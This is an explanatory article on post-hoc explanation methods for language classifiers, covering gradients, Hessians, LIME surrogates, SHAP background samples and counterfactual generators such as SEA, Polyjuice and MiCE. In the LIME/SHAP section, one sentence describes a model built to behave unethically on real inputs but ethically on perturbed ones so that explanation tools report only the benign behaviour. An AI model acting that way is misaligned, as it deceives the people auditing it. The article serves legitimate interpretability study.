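# Explanation methods that need an extra model, second derivatives or extra data: costs and assumptions

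## What an explanation method needs besides the model

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the intermediate numbers mean little to a person. Explanation methods try to provide something more useful, such as a list of the words that mattered or the training examples behind an answer. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training and leaves the network unchanged, whereas an *intrinsic* one relies on an architecture designed to be readable. Some post-hoc methods need only the trained network and an input. Others also need a second trained model, second derivatives, or data from outside the network's own training. These requirements affect both the resources an explanation takes and how far anyone should trust it.

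*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for networks that process language, uses the example of an imagined classifier that estimates whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The classifier correctly gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive and "we never feel anything for these characters" a 0.95 probability of being negative. But it misclassifies "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", giving it only a 0.18 probability of being negative. The word *handsome* may have outweighed *unfulfilling*, or the network may have learned from a few mislabelled reviews in its training data that suspense dramas are good. Checking the first possibility requires little more than the classifier itself (the *target model*, since it is the one to explain), while checking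 the second requires the training data and, in the best-known method, a good deal of extra mathematics.

### Activations, gradients and Hessians

The classifier splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. Activations change with the sentence, while the parameters, which are the weights adjusted in training, stay fixed.

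A *gradient* is a list of first derivatives: one number per variable, giving the rate at which some output changes when that variable changes slightly. The variables can be the parameters, as in training, or they can be the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the input version to explain image classifiers. Near a given image $I_0$ they approximate the score of class $c$ by a straight line,

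$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

and read a large entry of $w$ as a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. The method carries over to text with one adjustment. A word is not a continuous quantity, so one treats its encoding (a column of zeros with a single one at the word's place in the vocabulary) as if it were, takes the gradient, and collapses each token's column into a single size. Sizes are never negative, so the result can show that *unfulfilling* mattered but not which way it pushed.

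The gradient also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. For example, if a function rises with $x$ up to $x = 1$ and is flat from there on, its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, although setting $x$ to zero would reduce the output to zero. Networks contain many such flat stretches.

Differentiating a second time gives the *Hessian*, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 f / \partial \theta_i \partial \theta_j$. It describes curvature, or how the slope in one direction changes with movement in another. The gradient of a function of $n$ variables has $n$ entries, but the Hessian has $n^2$. For a classifier with 100 million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{16}$ entries and takes up 40 petabytes at four bytes per entry. So methods that need the Hessian of a network's parameters either approximate it or compute its products with vectors without constructing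 the full matrix.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Madsen and colleagues call the second quality "functionally-grounded", but "faithfulness" is more common.

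An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

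This advice is easy to neglect. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) tested three methods on a real version of the film-review classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT with extra training on the same kind of sentences. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave stable scores and picked out words like "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout, which combines the weights a network uses to mix information between tokens, often picked out punctuation instead. Kancharla rates the first method as highly faithful and the second as less reliable, but the criterion was whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the classifier relied on punctuation, a faithful explanation would have to show it. A mismatch with a reader's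 intuition is therefore a weak reason to doubt attention as an explanation, though there are other reasons to doubt it.

A better test is erasure, which means deleting the tokens that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. No method passes such tests everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary with the task and even with the input.

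### The three marks

Madsen and colleagues arrange explanation methods in a grid. The rows run from concrete explanations, such as highlighted tokens, to abstract ones, such as general rules about the whole model. The columns are ordered by how much information a method uses. The first column holds *black-box* methods, which only run the target model and use its output. The next columns hold methods that use a dataset, then gradients, then embeddings (the vectors a model stores for the words in its vocabulary). The last holds *white-box* methods, which may use anything inside the network. Madsen and colleagues describe both orderings as approximate.

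The columns alone understate what some methods require. Polyjuice and CAGE are in the black-box column because they use only the target model's predictions, but both also need a large text generator and a special dataset to train it on. The survey therefore adds marks for a supplementary model, a second-order derivative and a supplementary dataset. None of these marks covers checkpoints, the copies of a network's parameters that developers save during training. TracIn, a method that finds the training examples behind a prediction, cannot work without checkpoints.

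| Method | What the user gets | Mark | The extra ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | A paraphrase that changes the prediction | Model | A paraphrase generator |
| SEAR | Rewording rules that often change predictions | Model | The same kind of generator |
| MiCE | A counterfactual: a small edit that reverses the sentence's meaning and the prediction | Model | A text generator trained to fill in masked words |
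| Polyjuice | A counterfactual | Model and dataset | A generator trained on existing pairs of original and edited sentences |
| CAGE | A sentence giving a reason for the prediction | Model and dataset | A generator trained on reasons written by crowdworkers |
| Influence functions | The training examples that most affected the prediction | Second derivative | The inverse Hessian of the training loss |
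| Natural indirect effect | The parts of the network that carry a concept, such as gender | Dataset | Sentences built around the concept |
| Behavioural probes | The kinds of sentence on which the model fails | Dataset | Purpose-built test sentences |
| Structural probes | The linguistic properties that a small classifier can read off the activations | Dataset | Sentences with linguistic labels |

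The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Anchors and HotFlip have no mark. HotFlip uses gradients to find single-word swaps that make a prediction wrong. Representer point selection, another way to find relevant training examples, has a separate dagger because it needs only the dataset and white-box access.

Some of these decisions are debatable. A structural probe is itself a trained classifier, so it should have two marks instead of one if a supplementary model means any other model that must be trained before the explanation can be produced. LIME has no marks, although it fits a small regression to the target model's outputs around each input. The survey seems to reserve the model mark for large models that come from elsewhere, which is sensible but understates how many methods rely on a second model to explain the target. Similarly, the dataset mark covers only data beyond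 the target model's own, so influence functions don't receive it, even though they can't be used without the training set.

### The cost of a plain gradient

The plain gradient method is a convenient baseline for comparing the other methods. It takes one forward pass to compute the prediction and one backward pass to compute the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that it needs no annotation beyond the labels used to train the classifier.

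How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the arithmetic from a single matrix multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs two products of the same size. One gives the derivative with respect to the weights, and the other gives the derivative with respect to the incoming activations, which the layer before needs in order to continue. That makes 4 more, and 6 in all:

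$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

A ten-token review in a classifier with 100 million parameters thus takes about 6 billion operations, three times as many as the prediction alone. Explaining the input does not require the weight derivatives, so a careful implementation can skip them and use about 4 operations per parameter per token. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are negligible for a sentence and equal the rest in number only at tens of thousands of tokens in a large model.

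Memory is a less obvious requirement, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. By the textbook's figures, storing all of these results takes about 21 megabytes per token for a model with 64 layers and activations 8,192 numbers wide, which is trivial for one review. A gradient explains a single number, such as the probability of one class, so a model that writes text needs a separate backward pass for each output token to be explained.

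The gradient takes little compute, but it isn't a standard of correctness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement holds when the scores predict, within some tolerance, the effect of intervening on the input. Gradients fail this condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while a person asking about *unfulfilling* wants to know the effect of deleting or replacing the word. Methods that delete words have trouble with validity because the sentence they compare against, with words removed, is unlike the model's normal input.

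### Dependencies as costs and as assumptions

Each marked ingredient adds to the cost of a method. Someone has to train or find the second model and store it, pay people to label the data, or get permission to use a training set that a company would rather keep private. Part of this is a *set-up cost*, incurred once, before the first explanation. The rest is a *marginal cost*, added by each further explanation. Nearly all the cost of a labelled dataset is set-up cost.

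An ingredient is also an assumption, which is easier to overlook because a wrong ingredient still produces a normal-looking explanation, with no error message. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one trained scene classifier twice by the same method, changing only the collection of labelled images that supplied the concepts. The top concepts for the class "hockey arena" included *grandstand*, *goal* and *ice-rink* with one collection, but were *plaything* and *road* with the other. The researchers also labelled 123 of the network's neurons with each collection, and 60 of them got very different labels.

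The classifier was the same throughout, so the difference must have come from the images. Both explanations could still pick out something true about the model, since any explanation has to be selective. But a user who has only one of them can't tell how much of it describes the model and how much describes the dataset. The obvious check is to run the method again with a different dataset, which also has to be obtained.

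The Hessian comes from the target model and its training data, but methods that use it assume that their approximation of it is accurate enough. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, note that the exact calculation influence functions require is intractable for modern models. On small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, they found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. Reducing the computation therefore means making stronger assumptions about the Hessian.

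*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent survey, argues roughly that every post-hoc method is in the same position, because such methods "rely on auxiliary approximations rather than the model's native computation". That seems right for probes and LIME, but too sweeping for the plain gradient, which is an exact derivative of the function the network computes. Inferring "this word was important" from "the output is sensitive to this word" can still be a mistake, and no better ingredient would fix it.

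### Methods newer than the survey

Madsen and colleagues wrote when BERT was the typical model to explain, and they described GPT and T5 as "immensely complex". Today's language models are far larger, and several of the methods now used on them did not exist in 2021, but the three marks still apply.

Sparse autoencoders are supplementary models that rebuild a target model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Using one to explain the target model assumes that the dictionary reflects that model and isn't an accident of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting point, and in one large case only 30% of the dictionary entries were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features,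 Reproducible Subspaces*, found a milder problem in 96 autoencoders trained on the much smaller GPT-2. The entries that almost never recurred had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they spanned much the same region of activation space each time.

The same mark applies to activation verbalisers, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that these descriptions may often reflect the verbaliser's own world knowledge more than anything inside the target model.

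Influence functions normally require second derivatives of the loss. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on language models that they trained themselves. They point out that the formula assumes a network is at a true minimum of its loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction, which real networks seldom satisfy. One version replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which removes the need for second derivatives but assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions.

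## Surrogates and background samples in LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, which are among the most popular explanation methods, both use more than the target model and one input, though neither has a mark in Madsen and colleagues' grid. LIME fits a second, simpler model, and SHAP usually needs a sample of other inputs for comparison. Either addition can change the explanation a good deal.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

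Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may behave almost linearly close to any one input, so they fit a linear model there, called a *surrogate*, and read its weights as the explanation. For the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the method takes four steps:

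1. Perturb the review by deleting random sets of words. A row of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which words remain in each new text $z$.
2. Query the target model for its prediction $f(z)$ on each text.
3. Weight each text by its closeness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight falls as texts become less similar.
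4. Fit a linear model to the predictions, allowing at most $K$ words to have a non-zero weight:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } w.$$

If $f$ is the probability that the review is negative, a large negative weight on *handsome* would support the suspicion that the word misled the classifier. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero. They then refit the weights by least squares.

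One classifier in the LIME paper separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out text. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

LIME fits a new surrogate for each explanation and can then discard it, so it needs almost no set-up. Most of the computation for each explanation goes into querying the target model. With 5,000 perturbed inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes.

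### Random samples, kernel width and unrealistic inputs

Fitting a new surrogate to random samples each time also means that two explanations of the same prediction can differ. A five-word review has only 32 possible subsets of words, so a program could query the model on all of them. A thirty-word review has over a billion, and LIME uses a random sample of a few thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. In later use it has proved less stable, and *Green LIME* (2025) names instability between runs as the most frequent criticism. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but a different seed can still give a different explanation.

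Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used a random forest trained on six features from US census records to measure how much the sample affects explanations. Burger explained 250 predictions, each from 1,500 perturbed records drawn from the 150 most similar people in the training data. Drawing a second sample from the same people changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. This setting is fairly favourable because it has few features and realistic samples. A simple check for other settings is to run LIME several times and average the rank correlation between the results, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for images.

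More samples reduce this variation, but they don't show which kernel width to use. A wide kernel makes the surrogate describe the model's average behaviour over a large region, which may be wrong at the input itself. A narrow kernel leaves few samples with much weight, which makes the result noisier. Choosing a good width requires some idea of how sharply the target model's output bends near the input, and already knowing that reduces the need for LIME.

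In a separate experiment, Burger shows that a surrogate can fit well on average but poorly near the point it is meant to explain. Burger fitted logistic surrogates around each of 50 points near the decision boundary of a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of data. The squared difference between surrogate and network averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point. At the point itself, the two probabilities differed by 0.19 on average. Only 4.3% of the samples fell close to the point, so the errors there barely affected the overall score.

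Deleting words leaves unnatural texts such as "handsome but drama", and perturbing tabular data can also produce unrealistic records. LIME's standard sampler for tables draws each feature separately, using statistics from the training set. The tabular version therefore needs data as well as a surrogate, while the text version needs no data beyond the sentence. In Burger's census experiment, an anomaly detector flagged 36% of the standard sampler's records, compared with 10% of unseen real records. The top feature differed from the one found with realistic local samples in 90% of cases, and the surrogates fitted nearby real records less well. However, the standard sampler also covers a wider area, so unrealistic records may not be the only cause of these differences.

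Perturbed records can be impossible even when they preserve the correlations between features. When Burger added Gaussian noise to census records that included capital gains and losses, about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because one of these amounts became negative. Preserving the correlations barely changed this rate. If someone has neither gains nor losses, each amount has an even chance of becoming negative, so at least one does 75% of the time.

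Unrealistic inputs also make deception possible. Madsen and colleagues point out that someone could build a model that behaves unethically on real inputs but ethically on perturbed ones. LIME and SHAP would then describe the ethical behaviour, which real users never encounter.

### Why Shapley values need a background

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. In SHAP the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the features in a set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$, out of $M$ features, is

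$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added. The values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and $v(\emptyset)$, the prediction when no features are known. For a given $v$, no other way of dividing the credit has the same set of desirable properties.

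Nothing in the formula determines $v$, however. A loan classifier trained on payment history, savings and loan size cannot run on payment history alone. Something has to stand in for the other two numbers. SHAP usually takes them from a *background* dataset, a collection of other inputs, and averages the predictions:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the known values of the input and $Z_{\bar S}$ holds the remaining values from a random background row.

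A feature's Shapley value therefore depends on the background it is compared with, and different backgrounds can give different, equally correct values. For a linear model with this $v$, the Shapley value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's value minus its background average. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for every $1,000 of income. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets a contribution of +0.2 from income if the average income in the background is $30,000, and −0.2 if it is $50,000.

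For text models, SHAP can sometimes avoid background samples by replacing missing words with a mask token. Madsen and colleagues list SHAP in the black-box column, which makes sense for such models. But the mask is also a reference, much like the blank input in Integrated Gradients, and the result depends on how the model processes it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

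Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, also fits a linear surrogate. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one removes the limit on non-zero weights and replaces the proximity weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8. There is no kernel width to choose. If the regression covers every subset, it gives exactly the same answer as the Shapley formula, so here the surrogate is only a way of doing the sum.

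### Interventional and conditional values

The background formula for $v(S)$ draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. Researchers call this the *interventional* or *marginal* version. Lundberg and Lee had actually defined SHAP by the *conditional* version,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

which averages only over inputs that share the known values. It is hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional formula.

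When features are not independent, the two versions can give very different results. For example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ does not use its second input. Suppose that in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, both have mean 0, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
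| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Under the interventional version, knowing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its average of 0. Under the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$. With two features, each Shapley value averages the gain from arriving first and the gain from arriving second:

$$\text{Interventional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.$$

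$$\text{Conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12.$$

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the conditional version is wrong for explaining a model, since it credits a feature the model never uses. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the program's inputs. Changing a real attribute may change others, but anyone can set one input and leave the rest alone, and the inputs are the only causes of the output. The average output after such an intervention is exactly the interventional $v(S)$, whatever the causal relations outside the program.

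The usual reply is that interventions produce impossible inputs. In the example above, the interventional version evaluates the model at points such as (−1, 1), which never occur. This is harmless for $f = x_1$, but it matters for $f = 11x_1 - 10x_2$, which gives the same output on all real data because the two inputs are always equal. For this second model, the interventional version assigns 11 to $x_1$ and −10 to $x_2$. These values accurately describe the function but are of little use to someone who only wants to know how it treats real cases. The conditional version still assigns one half to each input, so it cannot distinguish the two models.

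Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value equals the change from setting a feature to its average.

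Chen and colleagues' other example was a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success, who cares about the data and hardly about the particular model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, but the conditional version spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. The conditional version can also expose proxies. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, it still gave that feature credit because body mass index correlates with waist size and other inputs.

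For explaining a target model, the interventional version seems the better default, and Chen and colleagues also favor it for most applications. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use it by default. A user who chooses it should still check whether strong correlations between features lead it to evaluate the model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

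The conditional version also usually needs another model to estimate the missing features, and that model can add assumptions of its own. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, compare many such models, including decision trees, autoencoders and TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN was the most accurate in most cases. Methods that assume a bell curve did better than TabPFN on simulated data that followed one, but they became notably worse when the data followed another distribution.

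### How much the background sample matters

Users of the interventional version still have to choose a background. Using the whole training set often takes too much computation, so people use a sample, commonly 100 rows in the official SHAP tutorials. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested the effect of changing only the sample. They trained a neural network to predict whether borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments, then explained 9,000 predictions five times each, drawing a new random background of 100 borrowers for each run. In comparisons between two runs, the set of three top-ranked features differed 49% of the time, and the top feature differed 43% of the time.

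Larger backgrounds helped. With 1,600 rows, the top three differed in 19% of comparisons. The price is steep, because, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) notes, SHAP's computation grows in proportion to the background. The borrower data has ten features and therefore 1,024 subsets, so a background of 100 rows already requires about 100,000 predictions per explanation. One run over all 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues around 24 hours on a single GPU, or roughly ten seconds each. (Some developers train a separate network to predict the values directly.)

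Sampling feature subsets can also make explanations vary. On a German credit dataset with 16 features, Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. Even with the full training set as the background, the top three features differed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for most methods. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, where the program could cover every subset, using the full training set removed essentially all the disagreement.

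Choosing a sample carefully can partly make up for its small size. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, select rows that together resemble the whole dataset. Their method often matches the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many rows. When Hwang and colleagues tried this on the borrower data, the top feature still changed between runs in 32% of comparisons.

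Stability alone is a poor guide to choosing a background sample. Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs barely differed when they used a common alternative to random samples, which summarises the training data as 100 cluster centres. But for a decision tree trained on the borrower data, the top three features disagreed with the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples. The cluster centres gave consistent results, but for a different comparison. The same caution applies to *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), which reports less variable SHAP values when the background resembles the input. Similar cases may well be the right comparison for an anomaly, but the explanation then shows how the input differs from its neighbours instead of from a typical day.

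### A replacement test for dependencies

These cases suggest that we can test whether a method depends on its extra ingredient by replacing the ingredient with a reasonable alternative, keeping the target model and input fixed, and comparing the explanations. If the replacement can change the explanation, the method depends on the ingredient.

LIME's explanation of a prediction depends on its surrogate, and can change if the kernel width changes or a small decision tree replaces the linear model. SHAP values depend on the background samples. Kernel SHAP computes them by fitting a regression, but they don't depend on it if it covers every subset of features, because summing the Shapley formula directly would give the same values. Counting the extra models would not show this difference, since LIME and Kernel SHAP each fit one.

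Repeating the test with larger background samples separates sampling error from the effect of choosing a different population. When two backgrounds are drawn at random from the same training set, their explanations become more similar as the samples grow, so more computation can reduce the disagreement. Explanations based on all applicants will still differ from those based only on successful applicants, however large the samples, so someone has to choose between the two populations and report the choice.

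A good fit to the target model cannot replace the test, because surrogates that fit about equally well can rank features differently. When Burger shuffled the columns of the local census samples, which broke the links between features, the top feature changed in 20% of cases. The surrogates' average squared error against the forest on nearby real records rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066.

If one replacement leaves the explanation unchanged, another might still change it, so a single test does not prove independence. An independent explanation, such as the plain gradient, can also still be wrong.

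Whether a method needs extra data also depends on who is using it. A bank using SHAP can draw the background sample from its own training records, so it needs no further data. An outside auditor who can only query the bank's model has to find a background sample elsewhere, and may get a different explanation of the same decision.

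## Text generators that write counterfactuals and explanations

LIME's deletions often leave unnatural text. A language model can propose fluent edits or explain a prediction in plain English. But it was trained on human-written text that usually has no connection to the target model, so what its edits and explanations reveal about the target depends on when the method queries the target and how it uses the output.

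### Paraphrases that change the prediction

A film-review classifier should make the same prediction for two sentences with the same meaning. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) search for cases where it doesn't. Their method, SEA (semantically equivalent adversaries), paraphrases a sentence by translating it into Portuguese and French and back into English, then runs each paraphrase through the target model until the prediction changes. The method needs extra translation models, which the authors trained on 2 million and 1 million sentence pairs.

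The paraphraser gives each rewording $x'$ of a sentence $x$ a probability $q(x' \mid x)$. These probabilities are hard to compare between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases splits its probability among them, and longer sentences are less likely in general. SEA therefore divides by the probability that the paraphraser returns the sentence unchanged:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{q(x' \mid x)}{q(x \mid x)}\right).$$

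A rewording counts as equivalent if its score $S$ reaches a threshold. Madsen and colleagues give the threshold as 0.8, and illustrate the method with an invented case in which "the best and most unpredictable comedy this year" scores 0.87 and lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.91 to 0.13. Ribeiro and colleagues actually used 0.0008, which they chose by asking crowdworkers to judge paraphrases. If the paraphraser returns a sentence unchanged with probability 0.02 and produces some rewording with probability 0.001, the rewording scores 0.05, which is well above 0.0008 but far below 0.8. A stricter threshold leaves fewer paraphrases to test, so the same classifier can look more robust.

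SEAR, the companion method, turns these edits into search-and-replace rules. For each edit that changed a prediction, it proposes the smallest replacement that reproduces the edit, along with versions that include a neighbouring word or use parts of speech instead of specific words. It keeps only rules that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time, by the same score. From these it picks a short list that changes as many different predictions as possible, which people then check.

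For a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, changing "movie" to "film" made 2% of the correct predictions wrong, and changing "is" to "was" made 4% wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with some graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rewording rules. These rules flipped 3.3% of the correct sentiment predictions, while the generated rules that the same people accepted as harmless rewordings flipped 10.9%.

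### Polyjuice and MiCE on one film review

A counterfactual changes both the input's meaning and the model's prediction. Polyjuice and MiCE both generate counterfactuals with a language model, but they use the target model at different stages.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 for about eight hours on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can also choose the type of change, such as negation or deletion, and where to make it. Madsen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" becomes "the year's worst and least unpredictable comedy". This step doesn't use the target model, so Polyjuice could produce the same sentence for any classifier.

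Polyjuice uses the target model to select which edits to show. In the survey's example, the edit lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.91 to 0.11. Wu and colleagues prefer surprising edits, so they use SHAP values to estimate how much each edit should change the prediction and keep those where the estimate is badly wrong. Some of these edits leave the prediction unchanged even though SHAP rated the altered words as important. If SHAP gives "best" a high value, an edit that replaces it with "worst" is unlikely to be selected. The selection also depends on SHAP's assumptions about what a missing word means.

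*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduces a method that uses the target model both to train a text generator and to explain predictions. MiCE first masks the words in the target's training reviews that have the largest gradients, then trains the language model T5 to fill the gaps when given the review's label. To explain a new review, it again masks the words with the largest gradients, but gives T5 the opposite label. It then runs the resulting texts through the target and, if none flips the prediction, keeps the most promising ones for another round.

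In Madsen and colleagues' illustration, the first edit produces "the year's worst and most unpredictable comedy". The target classifier still assigns a probability of 0.59 to a positive review, so the search continues. Changing "unpredictable" to "predictable" lowers the probability to 0.04, and the search stops. If the classifier had given more weight to "worst", it would have changed its prediction after the first edit, and the explanation would have been shorter.

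This search can require T5 to write 60 new texts in the first round and 180 in each later round, and each text needs a forward pass through the target model. Ross and colleagues set a limit of three rounds, so one explanation takes up to 420 forward passes and 7 backward passes, compared with one of each for a plain gradient. The search took 15 seconds for an average film review of about 230 tokens.

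MiCE did well by the standards that Ross and colleagues set. It flipped the prediction for all 5,000 film reviews in the test, with edits that averaged 17% of the review's length. On a harder multiple-choice reading test, it flipped 91.5% of predictions, with edits averaging 33%. One film review was full of praise and ended with a score of 7/10. MiCE changed the score to 4/10 and left the praise alone, and the prediction became negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 very small edits and found that MiCE changed numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the score, sometimes more than on everything else in the review.

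### Edits that the generator never proposes

Anyone can confirm a flip by running the edited review through the target model, regardless of how the generator produced the edit. A failed search is much weaker evidence, since it covers only the edits that the generator proposed. These methods all assume that the generator covers the edits that matter.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images and found that changing "color" to "colour" in the questions turned 2.2% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Their paraphraser was trained partly on European Parliament proceedings, which normally use British spelling. A paraphraser trained only on American text might never have produced the change, and the model would have seemed unaffected by spelling.

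Ribeiro and colleagues compared SEA with people, which gives a rough idea of how often SEA misses a valid paraphrase. They took 100 correctly classified film-review sentences and gave three crowdworkers ten attempts each to reword every sentence so that the prediction changed but the meaning didn't. This made 300 comparisons with SEA's best candidate. SEA had no valid paraphrase in 222 of them, and in 45 of those (20%) the crowdworker had found one. The true share of misses is probably higher, because people can't try every possible paraphrase in ten attempts.

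Most of the misses seem to occur because the paraphraser stays close to the original sentence. Its edits changed nine characters on average, while the crowdworkers' edits changed 43. One crowdworker flipped a prediction by rewriting "Also great directing and photography" as "Photography and directing were on point". Someone who saw only SEA's output could have concluded that the classifier handled rewordings of this review well.

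The same gap can affect a test of whether a repair worked. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the sentiment classifier on data altered by 16 of the generated rules, and its error rate on reviews altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. The retraining fixed most of the faults the rules had exposed, but the test used the same rules, so it couldn't detect faults the paraphraser had missed.

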